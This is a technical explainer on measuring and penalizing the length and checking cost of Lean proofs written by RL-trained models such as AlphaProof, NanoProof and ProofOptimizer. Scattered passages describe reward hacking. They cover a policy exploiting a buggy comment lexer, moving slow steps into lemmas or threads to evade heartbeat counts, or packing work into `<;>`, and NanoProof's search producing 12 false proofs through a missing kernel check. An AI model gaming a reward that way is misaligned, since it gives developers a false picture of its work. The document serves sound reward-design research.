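# Proof length, proof-term size and checking cost as targets for a reward penalty on machine-written Lean proofs

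## How a written Lean proof becomes the term that the kernel checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A user states a theorem in Lean's formal language and writes a proof, which Lean accepts only if every step follows from a small set of logical rules. Hundreds of people have used Lean to build Mathlib, a library of formalized mathematics whose reviewers read each contribution before adding it. AI developers now train language models to write Lean proofs too, usually with reinforcement learning. The developer samples a proof from the model, runs Lean on it, gives a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not, and updates the model to make rewarded proofs more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

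That reward is 1 for every correct proof, whether it takes ten lines or four thousand, so the update doesn't favor shorter proofs. Redundant steps don't lower the reward, and a spare command is worth adding if it might rescue a shaky step. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) blames this reward for the bloat in machine-written proofs. Its example is Seed-Prover's proof of Problem 1 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which ran to 4,357 lines and had 16 times as many characters as the informal proof. Proofs like that are hard for people to learn from, make poor training data for the next model, and compile slowly.

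A length penalty is the obvious repair. In a simple form the reward becomes

reward(x) = 1 − λ · min(1, C(x) / C₀) if Lean accepts the proof x, and 0 otherwise.

Here C(x) is some measure of the proof's size or cost, C₀ is a reference value that sets the scale, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much concision counts. Because λ is below 1, a correct proof always earns more than a failed one. Between two correct proofs x and y that stay under the cap, the difference in reward is λ · (C(y) − C(x)) / C₀, which depends on the proofs only through C. So the policy learns to lower C, and any cost that C leaves out goes unpenalized. The choice of C matters because each candidate measures a different part of what happens between the text of a proof and its final check, so the candidates don't all rise and fall together.

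### One theorem, three proofs

Lean processes a file one command at a time, and a theorem together with its proof is one command. The Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, divides this processing into stages (*Elaboration and Compilation*). A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, and macros rewrite shorthand into plainer syntax. Elaboration then translates the result into Lean's core language, which is much smaller and has no shorthand. If the proof consists of tactics, which are instructions for building parts of a proof, elaboration runs them. Elaboration produces a fully explicit proof term. Finally, the kernel, a small type checker, accepts or rejects the term.

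Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, uses a theorem small enough to follow all the way through: if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. With the names slightly changed, the proof is

```
theorem le_step (a b c : Nat) (hab : a ≤ b) (hbc : b ≤ c) :
    a ≤ c + 1 := by
  have hac : a ≤ c := Nat.le_trans hab hbc
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hac
```

The first tactic, `have`, establishes an intermediate claim, a ≤ c, from the fact that ≤ is transitive. The second finishes the proof with a library lemma: whatever is at most c is also at most c + 1. Elaboration turns the two tactics into one term:

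```
(fun hac : a ≤ c => Nat.le_succ_of_le hac) (Nat.le_trans hab hbc)
```

Lean treats a proof of "A implies B" as a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. The first bracket is a function that takes any proof of a ≤ c, under the name `hac`, and returns a proof of the theorem. The second bracket is the proof of a ≤ c that the function receives. Logicians call this kind of intermediate claim a cut.

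The theorem does not need the cut. A user can skip the tactics and write a term directly:

```
Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans hab hbc)
```

Even this proof needs elaboration, because both lemmas take arguments that the text omits. The kernel receives the full term, `@Nat.le_succ_of_le a c (@Nat.le_trans a b c hab hbc)`, and checks it from the inside out. `Nat.le_trans`, given those arguments, has type a ≤ c, which is what `Nat.le_succ_of_le` requires, and the type of the whole term must then match the theorem. If the lemma's conclusion has "the successor of c" where the theorem has "c + 1", the kernel unfolds the addition to check that these are the same number. This step is a small example of kernel reduction, which can take substantial computation in other proofs.

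A third proof has one word after `by`:

```
by omega
```

The tactic `omega` solves linear arithmetic problems over whole numbers. It assumes the negation of the goal, here c + 2 ≤ a, and looks for a combination of the available inequalities that gives a contradiction. Adding a ≤ b, b ≤ c and c + 2 ≤ a and canceling gives 2 ≤ 0, so the assumption was false. The kernel accepts this result only with a proof, so `omega` puts a derivation by contradiction into the proof term. The derivation translates the statements about natural numbers into statements about integers, combines the inequalities with the right multipliers, and justifies each step. It is far larger than the direct term, which needs only two lemmas, because it records the steps of a general method.

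All three terms go through the same check, and the tactics never reach the kernel. A bug in a tactic therefore cannot make Lean accept a false theorem, as the Lean Language Reference notes. This separation complicates a length penalty, because the policy writes only the proof text and the result of the kernel's check depends only on the term.

### What each measure counts

Here are the sizes of the three proofs under the simplest measures. The character counts exclude indentation and line breaks. The token counts follow the rules of Gu and colleagues. The node counts treat each lemma, each hypothesis and the `have` itself as one node and exclude the arguments that elaboration fills in.

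| | with `have` | direct term | `omega` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Characters | 67 | 40 | 5 |
| Lean tokens | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| Tactic calls | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Nodes in the proof term | 6 | 4 | a certificate, far larger |

The `omega` proof is easily the shortest in characters and tokens, but it produces the largest term. The `have` version is worse than the direct term on both measures, because it names a claim that it uses only once. If the proof used a ≤ c in several places, and the proof of a ≤ c were long, naming it would make the term smaller.

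Lines, characters and tokens all measure surface length, which a developer can count from the text without running the proof. Line count is the weakest measure, since Lean allows several tactics on one line. A character count penalizes long names, so it rewards a policy for giving hypotheses names like `h` and `g`. A Lean token count avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on line breaks or the length of names. Gu and colleagues count tokens with a short Python script. It treats a run of letters, digits, dots, underscores and apostrophes as one token, each operator on a list that includes `:=` and `<;>` as one token, and nearly every other symbol as its own token. Seed-Prover's 4,357 lines contain 36,478 tokens under these rules.

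The length count is meant to exclude comments, but the printed script can also exclude proof steps. Its rule for block comments deletes everything from the first opening mark to the last closing mark, including any proof steps between two block comments. Gu and colleagues do not report a model that found this flaw, but a policy rewarded for shorter proofs might, so a penalty should use a stricter lexer.

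Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Par for the Proof*, use Lean's own lexer in a system that shortens Lean proofs for a competition. The system loads the target file's imports before counting tokens, because an import can declare new notation that changes where one token ends and the next begins. An ordinary language-model tokenizer, tiktoken, was no substitute, since its counts matched none of the competition's 15 reference lengths. Lexers also differ in what they count. Rao and colleagues count `by grind`, a call to another automated tactic, as two tokens, whereas the Python script would drop the `by` and count one. Such differences hardly matter within a single training run, but they make token lengths only roughly comparable across papers.

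Tactic count is the number of tactic calls, regardless of how much each call does. `exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hac`, which applies one lemma, counts as one call, and so does `omega`, which runs a decision procedure.

The remaining measures require running Lean. Wall-clock time is the elapsed time while Lean processes the proof, normally including both elaboration and the kernel's check. It can also include startup and library loading, depending on when the timer starts. Gu and colleagues use Lean's profiler and subtract the time spent loading libraries, because this work is the same for every proof but its duration varies with what the machine has cached. Rao and colleagues timed one whole-file compile, including the start of a fresh container, at about four and a half minutes. When the process had already loaded the imports and the earlier part of the file, the median evaluation of a candidate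 proof took 5.7 seconds.

Once elaboration has finished, a developer can inspect the proof term and count its nodes, either as a tree or with repeated parts counted once. The last measure is kernel time, the time the kernel takes to check the finished term, excluding elaboration. Lean can export its terms for outside programs to read, so a developer can measure kernel time by giving the term to a checker on its own. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write such checkers, lists the core of the job as inference (working out the type of each expression), reduction (computing where necessary) and definitional equality (deciding whether two expressions are equal by definition). The official kernel is written in C++, and there are independent ones in Rust and Lean, so kernel time depends on the kernel as well as the machine.

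### Heartbeats

Time in seconds is a poor basis for a reward because the same proof takes longer on an old processor or on a machine busy with other proofs, and reinforcement learning keeps its machines busy. Lean's developers had a similar problem with timeouts, because a proof that compiled on one computer should not time out on another. They addressed it by counting heartbeats, which the Lean Language Reference's *Timing* defines as the number of "small" memory allocations on the current thread. Elaboration builds new expressions, and each new piece takes a small allocation, so the count rises roughly with the amount of work and does not depend on the processor's speed.

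Lean stops a command that makes too many memory allocations. The limit is set by the option `maxHeartbeats`, which is typically 200,000 according to Mathlib's documentation. Each unit is 1,000 allocations, so the limit allows 200 million. The search for typeclass instances, in which Lean works out, for example, what "+" means for a given kind of number, has its own limit of 20,000 units by default, according to Lean's *Instance Synthesis*. Raising the main limit does not always prevent an error. In *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases?*, Robert (2025) set it to a billion at the top of a file and still got an error from a tactic that had stopped at 200,000.

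Lean restarts the heartbeat count at each command. In *Heartbeats*, a thread on Lean's public chat, Dorais (2021) asked whether splitting a long proof into lemmas would help it stay under the limit, and Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, answered that it would. If a penalty counts only the main theorem's heartbeats, a policy can avoid the penalty for slow steps by moving them into lemmas above the theorem. Summing the heartbeats of all the commands that the policy wrote prevents this.

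Heartbeat counts are nearly, but not perfectly, reproducible. Mathlib has a command that repeats a measurement ten times, and its documentation gives the example of a one-line definition that used 7 units on some runs and 8 on others. For a real proof, this variation is negligible. Rao and colleagues found that counts from several proofs measured side by side agreed with one-at-a-time counts to within a few raw allocations. Changing versions can have a larger effect. Mathlib's documentation asks contributors not to set limits too tightly, because an unrelated change to the library can push a proof over its limit. Two heartbeat counts are comparable only if the Lean and library versions are the same, so a training run should pin both.

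The counter can also understate the resources a program uses. De Moura noted in the same discussion that a program which allocates a few large blocks of memory registers few heartbeats, however large the blocks are. Kyle Miller added in a 2023 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive that the counter includes comparisons of expressions as well as allocations, and that it is specific to one thread, so it can miss work done on another. Recent versions of Lean can elaborate parts of a file in parallel, so both Gu and colleagues and Rao and colleagues switched that feature off before measuring. A policy that is allowed to write its own Lean programs inside a proof could in principle start a second thread itself, and a carefully designed reward would rule that out.

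When parallel elaboration is off, the heartbeat count can also include the kernel's work. Three of the problems that Rao and colleagues worked on had very short proofs whose heartbeats came from kernel reduction. A heartbeat total therefore does not measure elaboration alone or checking alone.

The word "heartbeat" has two meanings, even in Lean's own documentation. The internal counter goes up by one for each allocation, but the options and commands that users see divide that count by 1,000. According to Lean's documentation for programmers, they should do the same before comparing the counter with user-facing values. Gu and colleagues measure with Mathlib's command, which has already divided by 1,000, and then report thousands of the result, so their "36.3 K" for the average original proof on the miniF2F benchmark means 36,300 user-facing heartbeats. Rao and colleagues report thousands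 of the internal count, so their "797 kHB" for one shortened proof means 797 user-facing heartbeats. That is about 45 times fewer than the average Gu and colleagues report, even though 797 is about 22 times 36.3.

Comparing a figure with the one for a trivial theorem catches most mistakes of this kind. In Mathlib's documentation, proving 42 = 6 × 7 takes about 51 units. If an average competition proof seems to take only 36, the figure is missing a factor of a thousand.

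### Tree size and shared size

The size of a proof term also has two meanings, and they can differ by far more than a thousand. Take a term t(0) that consists of a single node, and build larger ones by the rule

t(n+1) = f(t(n), t(n)),

where f together with its two arguments adds one node. So t(1) is f(t(0), t(0)), t(2) is f(t(1), t(1)), and so on. Written out as a tree, each term contains two full copies of the one before. If T(n) is the number of nodes, then T(0) = 1 and T(n+1) = 2 · T(n) + 1, which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. At n = 20 the tree has 2,097,151 nodes.

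But the two copies are identical, so a computer can store t(0) once, then a node for t(1) that points to it twice, then a node for t(2) that points twice to t(1). At n = 20 that makes 21 nodes. The count with every copy written out is the tree size, and the count with each distinct part stored once is the shared size. This technique is called hash-consing. The program gives each distinct part a fingerprint and doesn't store a part again if its fingerprint is already recorded. It can also calculate the tree size without building the tree, by adding up the copies arithmetically. Aryal relies on this for Mathlib proofs whose fully expanded forms no computer could hold.

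An author can get much of the same saving by using `have` in the proof text. The author names t(1), uses that name twice to build t(2), names t(2), and so on. With nineteen names and a final step, the resulting term has 79 nodes, even when counted as a tree. The saving is in the term itself, so it does not depend on how the computer stores the term.

Penalizing tree size and penalizing shared size give a policy different incentives. Tree size counts every copy of a repeated subterm, so penalizing it encourages the policy to name what it reuses, as a good mathematician does with a lemma. But tree size can be two million for a term that a checker handles in 21 steps by caching earlier results. Shared size is closer to what the computer stores and, if the checker caches results, to the number of distinct subterms it must examine. However, penalizing shared size gives the policy little reason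 to remove repetition, because extra copies add almost nothing to it. Neither size measures the computation that a node may trigger in the kernel.

### Where the measures come apart

A short proof text can produce a large term. `omega` produced one for a theorem that can be proved with two lemmas, and it tends to inflate terms less than many other tactics do. A penalty on tokens or tactic calls rewards the policy for leaving as much as possible to automation, regardless of the size of the resulting term.

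A small term can take a lot of computation to check. Some proofs require the kernel to run a procedure and confirm that the answer is true. One of the three problems just mentioned, from a physics library, has an original proof of four tokens that uses 64,051 units, nearly a third of the usual limit. The speed of checking also depends on how the functions involved are defined. The Lean Language Reference warns that functions whose recursion needs a separate proof of termination often run more slowly in the kernel. None of this is visible in the proof's text, and the number of nodes in the term reflects little of it.

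A long search can also produce a small term. Suppose a proof tries `grind`, fails after a hundred million allocations, and falls back on `omega`. The finished term contains only the certificate from `omega`. Heartbeats and wall-clock time include the failed search, while term size and kernel time do not. Whether a penalty should count that search depends on who has to run it. Everyone who compiles the source file repeats it, but someone who checks only the finished term does not.

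## Charging for each tactic: AlphaProof and tree-search provers

For provers that write a proof one tactic at a time, the obvious way to penalize length is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each tactic. The best known of these provers is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced after it and a geometry program had together solved four of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof starts with the theorem as a single open goal, a statement still to be proved. A neural network proposes several tactics, Lean runs them, and each one that works either closes the goal or replaces it with new goals. Repeating this builds a tree. At each goal, AlphaProof needs only one tactic that works, but it must then prove every goal that tactic leaves. Monte Carlo tree search chooses where to search next, favoring the tactics that have looked best so far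 according to the network's estimate of how each open goal will turn out.

### What AlphaProof charges

Cosler, Cremers and colleagues (2026), in *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs*, describe AlphaProof's reward as a penalty on each proof step. They use the same scheme, with a reward of −1 per step, in a prover for Tamarin, a tool that checks security protocols. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) defines the network's value estimate as the expected total reward from the current goal to the end of the proof. Because each step is penalized, a value near 0 means the proof is almost finished, and a large negative value means many steps remain or the search has reached a dead end.

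In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give AlphaProof's network 64 bins for this estimate and use a discount of 0.99 in the search. The scoring rule that Cosler and colleagues adopt from AlphaProof raises the discount to the power of roughly the number of tactics still needed. The score is about 0.9 with ten tactics remaining and a little over 0.5 with 64. Each tactic saved raises the score by about 1 percent, which is a steady but mild incentive for short proofs.

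When a tactic leaves several goals, the worst one sets the return:

return(g) = −1 + min(return(g₁), …, return(gₘ)),

where g₁ to gₘ are the goals that the tactic leaves, and the minimum counts as 0 if there are none. If one goal needs three more tactics and the other needs eight, the return is −9. Adding the branches would give −12. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, AlphaProof works on the goal with the worst estimate first, because the longest branch determines when the whole proof is done.

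*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) presents an open-source Lean prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. The paper defines the reward as −d, where d is the depth of the proof tree. The value estimate is also measured in tactics, as the predicted depth of the remaining proof in bins from 1 to 64.

The penalty therefore depends on the longest branch of the proof, not on the tactic count as section 1 used the term. A proof whose first tactic splits the theorem into eight goals, each needing three more tactics, has 25 tactics and earns −4, while a straight proof with five tactics earns −5. Kripner and Straka want this because separate goals can be searched independently, but anyone who reads or compiles the proof has to get through all 25 tactics. Cutting a tactic from one of the shorter branches doesn't change the reward for the theorem. The search partly makes up for this because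 it chooses tactics at each goal using that goal's own estimate, so it still rates a long detour on a side branch as worse than a short one.

A penalty can also count the steps in all branches instead of only the longest. *QEDCartographer* (2024), a prover for the Coq proof assistant, multiplies the values of the goals that a tactic produces. Each goal's value is 0.9 raised to the estimated number of steps left, so a goal one step from completion has value 0.9 and a goal five steps away has value 0.59. Their product is about 0.53, or 0.9⁶, which corresponds to six steps, while the longest branch alone would count as five. A Lean developer would not need new data to use the sum, because the human proofs on which NanoProof first trains include both the depth and the total size of the remaining proof at every goal.

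### Why a count suits a search

A search has to compare unfinished proofs, and few measures work on them. An unfinished proof term has holes, and the size of the missing pieces is unknown. If repeated subterms are counted only once, the sizes of separate branches can't simply be added, because two branches may contain the same subterm. The number of tactics used so far is known as soon as Lean accepts the latest one, and it is the same on every machine. It also adds along a branch, so the search can combine the number of tactics already used with an estimate of the number still needed.

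A fixed penalty per tactic is also harder to exploit than a reward for progress. *TacticZero* (2021), an earlier prover, gave a reward of 0.1 for a tactic that produced new subgoals, 0.2 for one that solved a subgoal, and -0.1 for any other step. Splitting off a trivial subgoal and solving it earned 0.3. To discourage such detours, the system relied on a penalty of 5 for failed attempts. With a fixed penalty of 1 per tactic, the same detour always lowers the total reward.

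Counting tokens has many of these advantages too. *LEVER* (2026) searches a similar tree with costs measured in dollars and Lean tokens. A language model reads each open goal and predicts the length of its proof by picking one of seven bins, on a scale from 512 to 16,384 tokens. Calls of this kind, including those that forecast dollar cost, account for 0.89% of the system's spending. The main advantage of counting tactics over tokens is simplicity, since every step counts the same and any human proof already broken into steps supplies labels for the estimate.

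The case for charging for each tactic is weaker outside tree search. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) added a tactic count to the reward of a model that writes whole proofs, as one of five measures of proof quality, and reported no obvious improvement.

### Pruning what the search leaves behind

A charge per tactic doesn't keep redundant tactics out of the proofs that a search finds, so NanoProof prunes each proof before training on it. It deletes a tactic that isn't the last on its branch and runs the next tactic on the goal the deleted one had acted on. Lean then reruns everything below that point. If the goal still closes, NanoProof keeps the deletion. If the deleted tactic had left several goals, NanoProof tries each of their subproofs on the earlier goal and needs only one to succeed.

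After every deletion the program starts again from the beginning, because one tactic may become removable only once another has gone. Suppose the goal is a + b ≤ b + a + 1 and the search has found

```
have h := Nat.add_comm a b
rw [h]
omega
```

The program can't delete the first line yet because the second line uses `h`, but it can delete the second line because `omega` proves the original inequality by itself. Nothing then refers to `h`, so the program deletes the first line on the next pass.

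In a representative training run, Kripner and Straka could simplify 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic. In their example, the search proved that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) for complex x using 30 tactics, most of them rewrites that move terms around or swap the order of a sum. Pruning leaves three: a rewrite that brings everything to one side; `ring_nf`, which puts an algebraic expression into a standard form; and `norm_num`, which does arithmetic with numerals. This takes at most 434 trial deletions, which is practical when Lean reruns only part of the proof each time. Only the pruned version goes into the store of proofs from which the network learns.

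Pruning misses tactics that can only be removed in pairs. A proof may swap the order of a sum, simplify something else, and swap the sum back. Deleting either swap alone can break the proof, so both stay. NanoProof rejects any tactic that leads back to an earlier goal on the same branch, which removed 18% of otherwise valid tactics in one run. This check misses the two swaps because the simplification between them keeps the goal from repeating. Pruning also doesn't check whether the remaining calls have become slower. For example, `ring_nf` may take longer after a rewrite that looked redundant is removed.

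### Fewest steps or least time

Kripner and Straka did not train a version without pruning, so the 59% measures how much was redundant, not how much pruning helped. HyperTree Proof Search, a prover that Meta AI built in 2022, provides better evidence of pruning's effect. After a successful search, it picked a minimal proof and trained on the tactics in it. In Equations, an environment for proving identities and inequalities from elementary rules, the prover solved 78.1% of a set of identities when it learned only from minimal proofs of the goals it had solved, and 40.6% when it learned from all the proofs it had found. In Metamath, a proof language with very small steps, learning from minimal proofs of the main theorem raised the success rate on validation problems from 57.4% to 68.6%.

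"Minimal" meant the fewest steps in Metamath and Equations, but the least total CPU time in Lean. Each step in Equations applies one elementary rule, so the number of steps is a fair measure of the work. Proving that (x − y) − (x + y) + 2y = 0 takes 22 steps in Equations, while `ring` proves it in one call in Lean. The developers worried that a model rewarded for few steps would rely on such automation and never learn the underlying arguments.

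They tested this by training one model on the Lean proofs with the least CPU time and another on those with the least depth, the quantity that AlphaProof later penalized. The frequencies of some tactics in the two models were:

| Tactic | Least depth | Least CPU time |
|---|---|---|
| `simp` | 62 | 38 |
| `linarith` | 66 | 66 |
| `ring` | 21 | 20 |
| `rewrite` | 20 | 65 |
| `apply` | 11 | 35 |
| `exact` | 4 | 17 |

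Use of `simp`, which rewrites with a large set of library lemmas, fell relative to tactics that name the lemma they use. Use of `linarith`, which handles linear inequalities, and `ring` barely changed, perhaps because spelling out their arithmetic by hand is seldom worthwhile. After three days, the model trained on CPU time had solved 50.4% of the miniF2F validation problems, compared with 47.5% for the other model, and the share of its tactics that timed out was 40% smaller. A three-point gap between two runs is weak evidence that training on CPU time makes a better prover. The change in style is much larger and is in the direction the developers expected.

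### What one tactic can hold

A single step in AlphaProof's published proofs can contain several tactic calls. Its proof of Problem 2 from the 2020 Olympiad, an inequality in four variables, has two tactics. The first applies the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and its arguments contain five calls to `linarith` that supply side conditions. The second calls `nlinarith`, which multiplies known inequalities together to look for a contradiction, with a list of five hints. The penalty would be 2 if it counted only search steps and 7 if it also counted the nested calls. Neither count includes the hints, although each one gives `nlinarith` more products to consider.

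A per-tactic penalty therefore depends on what a system accepts as one tactic. When Kripner and Straka prepare human proofs for training, they turn nested proofs into separate goals and split a chain such as `rw [a, b, c]` into three rewrites, which makes the steps more nearly equal. But a penalty on depth rewards the policy for rejoining the rewrites, because the chain counts as one step and the separate rewrites count as three. NanoProof limits each tactic to 24 language-model tokens, which excludes the longest argument lists and would rule out AlphaProof's two-tactic proof.

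Combinators get around a length limit of that kind. In Lean, `t <;> s` runs the tactic `t` and then runs `s` on every goal that `t` leaves. Consider a theorem with an easy general proof and a pointless restriction:

```
theorem le_square (n : Nat) (h : n < 100) : n ≤ n * n
```

One library lemma proves it. A brute-force proof also works, using `interval_cases n` to split the goal into 100 cases, one for each value of n, and `norm_num` to check each case.

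| Proof | Depth | Search steps in the whole tree | Goals checked by `norm_num` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `exact Nat.le_mul_self n` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `interval_cases n`, then `norm_num` at each goal | 2 | 101 | 100 |
| `interval_cases n <;> norm_num` | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The first and last proofs get the same reward whether the developer charges for depth or for the sum. Lean does about a hundred times as many checks for the last proof as for the first, and each check adds a certificate to the proof term. Changing the bound from 100 to 200 would double the work and leave the charge at 1. Charging for depth barely penalizes the middle proof. Charging for the sum does penalize it, but the policy can avoid the larger charge by using `<;>`. Counting the calls inside a combinator would raise the last proof's charge only to 2 or 3, because the text contains `norm_num` once however often it runs.

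*Leanabell-Prover-V2* uses an experimental reward that includes an "automation level" in addition to the tactic count. This measure looks up each tactic's power in a table and treats `ring`, `simp` and `linarith` as signs of quality.

### Time limits and search budgets

A defender of the tactic count can reply that no prover lets a tactic run forever. *TacticZero* stopped each tactic after 0.1 seconds and each attempt after 50 steps, so the tactics in an attempt could take at most five seconds. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) sets a 15-second timeout for Lean. Its reward scores each tactic for correctness, not length. AlphaProof limits the number of simulations, which are single passes of the search down the tree. The first attempt at a theorem gets 250 simulations, and the limit grows by 17% after each failure, up to 16,000.

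These limits rule out the worst cases, but the two kinds rule out different ones. A simulation budget rules out wide trees. NanoProof trains with 64 simulations per attempt, and a simulation normally expands one goal, so the search can't finish the version of `le_square` with 100 separate goals, whereas the version with `<;>` needs only one expansion. A simulation budget thus gives the policy one more reason to pack work into a single tactic, since a slow tactic uses no more of the budget than a fast one.

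A time limit per tactic constrains the packed version only if it runs longer than the limit. If a plain rewrite takes a millisecond, two tactics with the same charge can differ a hundredfold in running time under a limit of 0.1 seconds, and ten-thousandfold under a limit of ten seconds. A limit low enough to force the prover to use fast tactics would also leave some theorems unproved, because some useful calls to `nlinarith` are slow. HyperTree Proof Search had timeouts in both of its Lean runs, and the model trained on depth still relied more on slow automation.

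A prover will probably find tactics that take a lot of computation but stay under a limit. NanoProof's search exploited a similar gap when an earlier version of its interface to Lean did not run the kernel's check after each tactic, finding 12 false proofs of miniF2F validation problems that the interface accepted. Kripner and Straka fixed this by checking each new piece of the proof term as the tactic produces it. No such check exists for a tactic that is correct but takes a lot of computation, so the reward has to account for that computation if the policy is to avoid the tactic. Cosler and colleagues, whose steps are slow because each one calls Tamarin's constraint solver, keep the charge of 1 per step and add penalties for branching, slow calls and timeouts.

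## Rewarding fewer tokens: ProofOptimizer

A token count captures some of the length that a tactic count misses. If a proof packs five calls to `linarith` into the arguments of a single tactic, each call still adds to the total, because every word, bracket and hint is counted. ProofOptimizer takes a proof that Lean already accepts and writes a shorter one for the same theorem. It shows how much a model can reduce the token count, and how compile time changes as a result. *LeanPolish* (2026) lists several systems of this kind, most of which prompt an existing language model. ProofOptimizer and the later ImProver 2 instead use 7-billion-parameter models trained for the task.

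### What counts as short

Gu and colleagues apply the Python script from section 1 to everything after the theorem statement. One of their examples gives three linear equations in a, b and c and asks for a proof that abc = −56. The original proof has 214 tokens and works out each unknown separately, with intermediate claims along the way. ProofOptimizer's version is

```
have : a = -4 := by linarith
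subst_vars
nlinarith
```

The first line has nine tokens and the other two have one each, so the length is 11.

The script is meant to ignore layout, but it counts a blank line as one token. It also leaves a blank line behind when it strips a comment that is on its own line. Deleting blank lines or such comments therefore lowers the token count slightly without changing the proof.

Training required a large supply of long proofs. Gu and colleagues trained a model to turn written solutions into Lean outlines, then made each step a separate theorem, for a total of 518,000. They removed the 41% that a fixed list of automated tactics could prove. Goedel-Prover-V2, a 32-billion-parameter prover, made four attempts at each remaining theorem and proved 145,000 of them. Its proofs average 334 tokens, and the longest has 10,958.

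In a Zulip thread, Lean developer Kim Morrison called it "a bit scary" to take all the training proofs from one prover, Goedel-Prover-V2. A model trained this way might mostly learn to remove patterns common in that prover's proofs, such as proving a claim under one name and then restating it under another. The main evaluation wouldn't reveal this, because its proofs come from the same prover.

### Expert iteration and the 0.8 threshold

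Gu and colleagues first trained the model by expert iteration. In each round, the model rewrote every proof four times, and Lean discarded the invalid rewrites. The shortest valid one became a training example if it had at most 80% as many tokens as the proof it replaced. The model then trained on these pairs of long and short proofs, and the next round started from the shortened versions.

If the best rewrite of a 200-token proof has 170 tokens, the pair stays out of the training set because the limit is 160 (0.8 × 200), but the next round still starts from the 170-token version. If that round produces a 140-token proof, the new pair also misses its limit, which is 136 (0.8 × 170). However, Gu and colleagues also pair each new rewrite with the proof that began the chain, and the cut from 200 to 140 tokens is 30%, which is enough to qualify.

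The threshold keeps the model from training on trivial edits, but it doesn't penalize slow proofs. As long as Lean finishes, a 100-token proof that takes a minute to check ranks above a 101-token proof that takes a second.

### The reward in reinforcement learning

For a second version of the model, Gu and colleagues stopped after two rounds of expert iteration and switched to reinforcement learning. Write x for the original proof, y for the rewrite, and |x| and |y| for their token counts. The October 2025 paper prints the reward for a valid rewrite that is no longer than the original as (|y| − |x|)/|x|. That is negative whenever y is shorter, so a model trained on it would do best by copying the original or by failing, both of which earn 0. Gu and colleagues evidently mean relative shortening:

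R(x, y) = (|x| − |y|) / |x| if Lean accepts y and |y| ≤ |x|, and 0 otherwise.

Gu and colleagues give the formula in this form in the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The reward is 0.75 for cutting a proof from 200 tokens to 50 or from 2,000 to 500.

This reward is the length penalty from section 1 with C₀ set to the length of the original proof and λ set to 1, so a correct rewrite that saves nothing earns the same as a broken one. That does little harm in a rewriter, since the user still has the original, but it can favor risky rewrites over safe ones. A rewrite that would cut 90% of the tokens and has an even chance of compiling earns 0.45 on average, while one that is certain to compile and cuts 40% earns 0.40. A prover that writes proofs from scratch has no original to fall back on, so its reward should keep λ below 1.

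The training algorithm is a variant of GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. The model generates eight rewrites of a proof, and each one's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the eight. A positive advantage makes a rewrite more likely, and a negative one less likely. Suppose four rewrites of a 200-token proof fail and earn 0, and the others have 180, 150, 100 and 40 tokens. Those four earn 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, so the average over all eight is about 0.21. The 40-token rewrite gets an advantage of 0.59. The 180-token rewrite gets −0.11, so the update makes it less likely even though it is correct and shorter than the original.

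### Better single attempts, less variety

Gu and colleagues evaluated ProofOptimizer on 194 proofs of miniF2F problems and 75 proofs from PutnamBench, a benchmark drawn from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Lean's linter first removed tactics that do nothing. The table gives the average percentage by which ProofOptimizer shortened the resulting proofs, using either a single rewrite or the shortest correct one out of 32.

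| Training | miniF2F, 1 rewrite | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, 1 rewrite | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on shortening | 17.6 | 56.2 | 3.9 | 20.5 |
| Two rounds of expert iteration | 45.1 | 70.6 | 6.9 | 24.7 |
| Three rounds of expert iteration | 49.0 | 72.3 | 8.2 | 26.3 |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 70.9 | 14.9 | 21.1 |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning on the evaluation proofs | 72.5 | 73.4 | 23.8 | 24.2 |

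The gain from reinforcement learning was almost entirely in the first rewrite. On PutnamBench, a single rewrite shortened proofs by 14.9%, up from 6.9% before reinforcement learning. But 31 further rewrites added only about 6 points, compared with 18 before, because the rewrites had become too similar for extra attempts to help much. Other researchers have also seen this loss of diversity in reinforcement learning. The best-of-32 figure for PutnamBench was lower than the starting model's, but Gu and colleagues' training curves show it rising slightly during the run, so the drop may come partly from differences in evaluation.

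In the last row, the model trained on the same proofs it was scored on. The result shows how far the method can shorten a fixed set of proofs, but it is little evidence of how well the method would shorten new ones.

Provers usually make many attempts at a hard theorem and need only one to work, so a length penalty that makes the attempts shorter but less diverse could reduce the number of theorems solved. ProofOptimizer can't measure the size of this effect, because it always starts with a correct proof and its reward combines correctness with length. A fair test would train two provers with the same reinforcement learning setup, one with the length term and one without.

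### Shortening in rounds

The best-known results come from the model trained with three rounds of expert iteration, not the one trained with reinforcement learning. Gu and colleagues sample 64 rewrites of a proof, keep the shortest correct one, and sample 64 rewrites of that. After six rounds, they do two more with 1,024 samples each, totaling 2,432 rewrites per theorem. The expert-iteration model suits this method better because its rewrites are more varied, which matters when a method depends on so many samples.

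Mean proof length fell from 334 tokens to 75 on miniF2F and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench. The first round alone brought the miniF2F mean down to 144. Gu and colleagues report average cuts of 87.9% and 57.2%. These are larger than the cut in mean length, which is 78% on miniF2F, because they average the percentage cut for each proof. A short proof that shrinks to one line therefore counts as much as a long one that barely changes. Long proofs are harder to shorten because the model has trouble keeping them correct.

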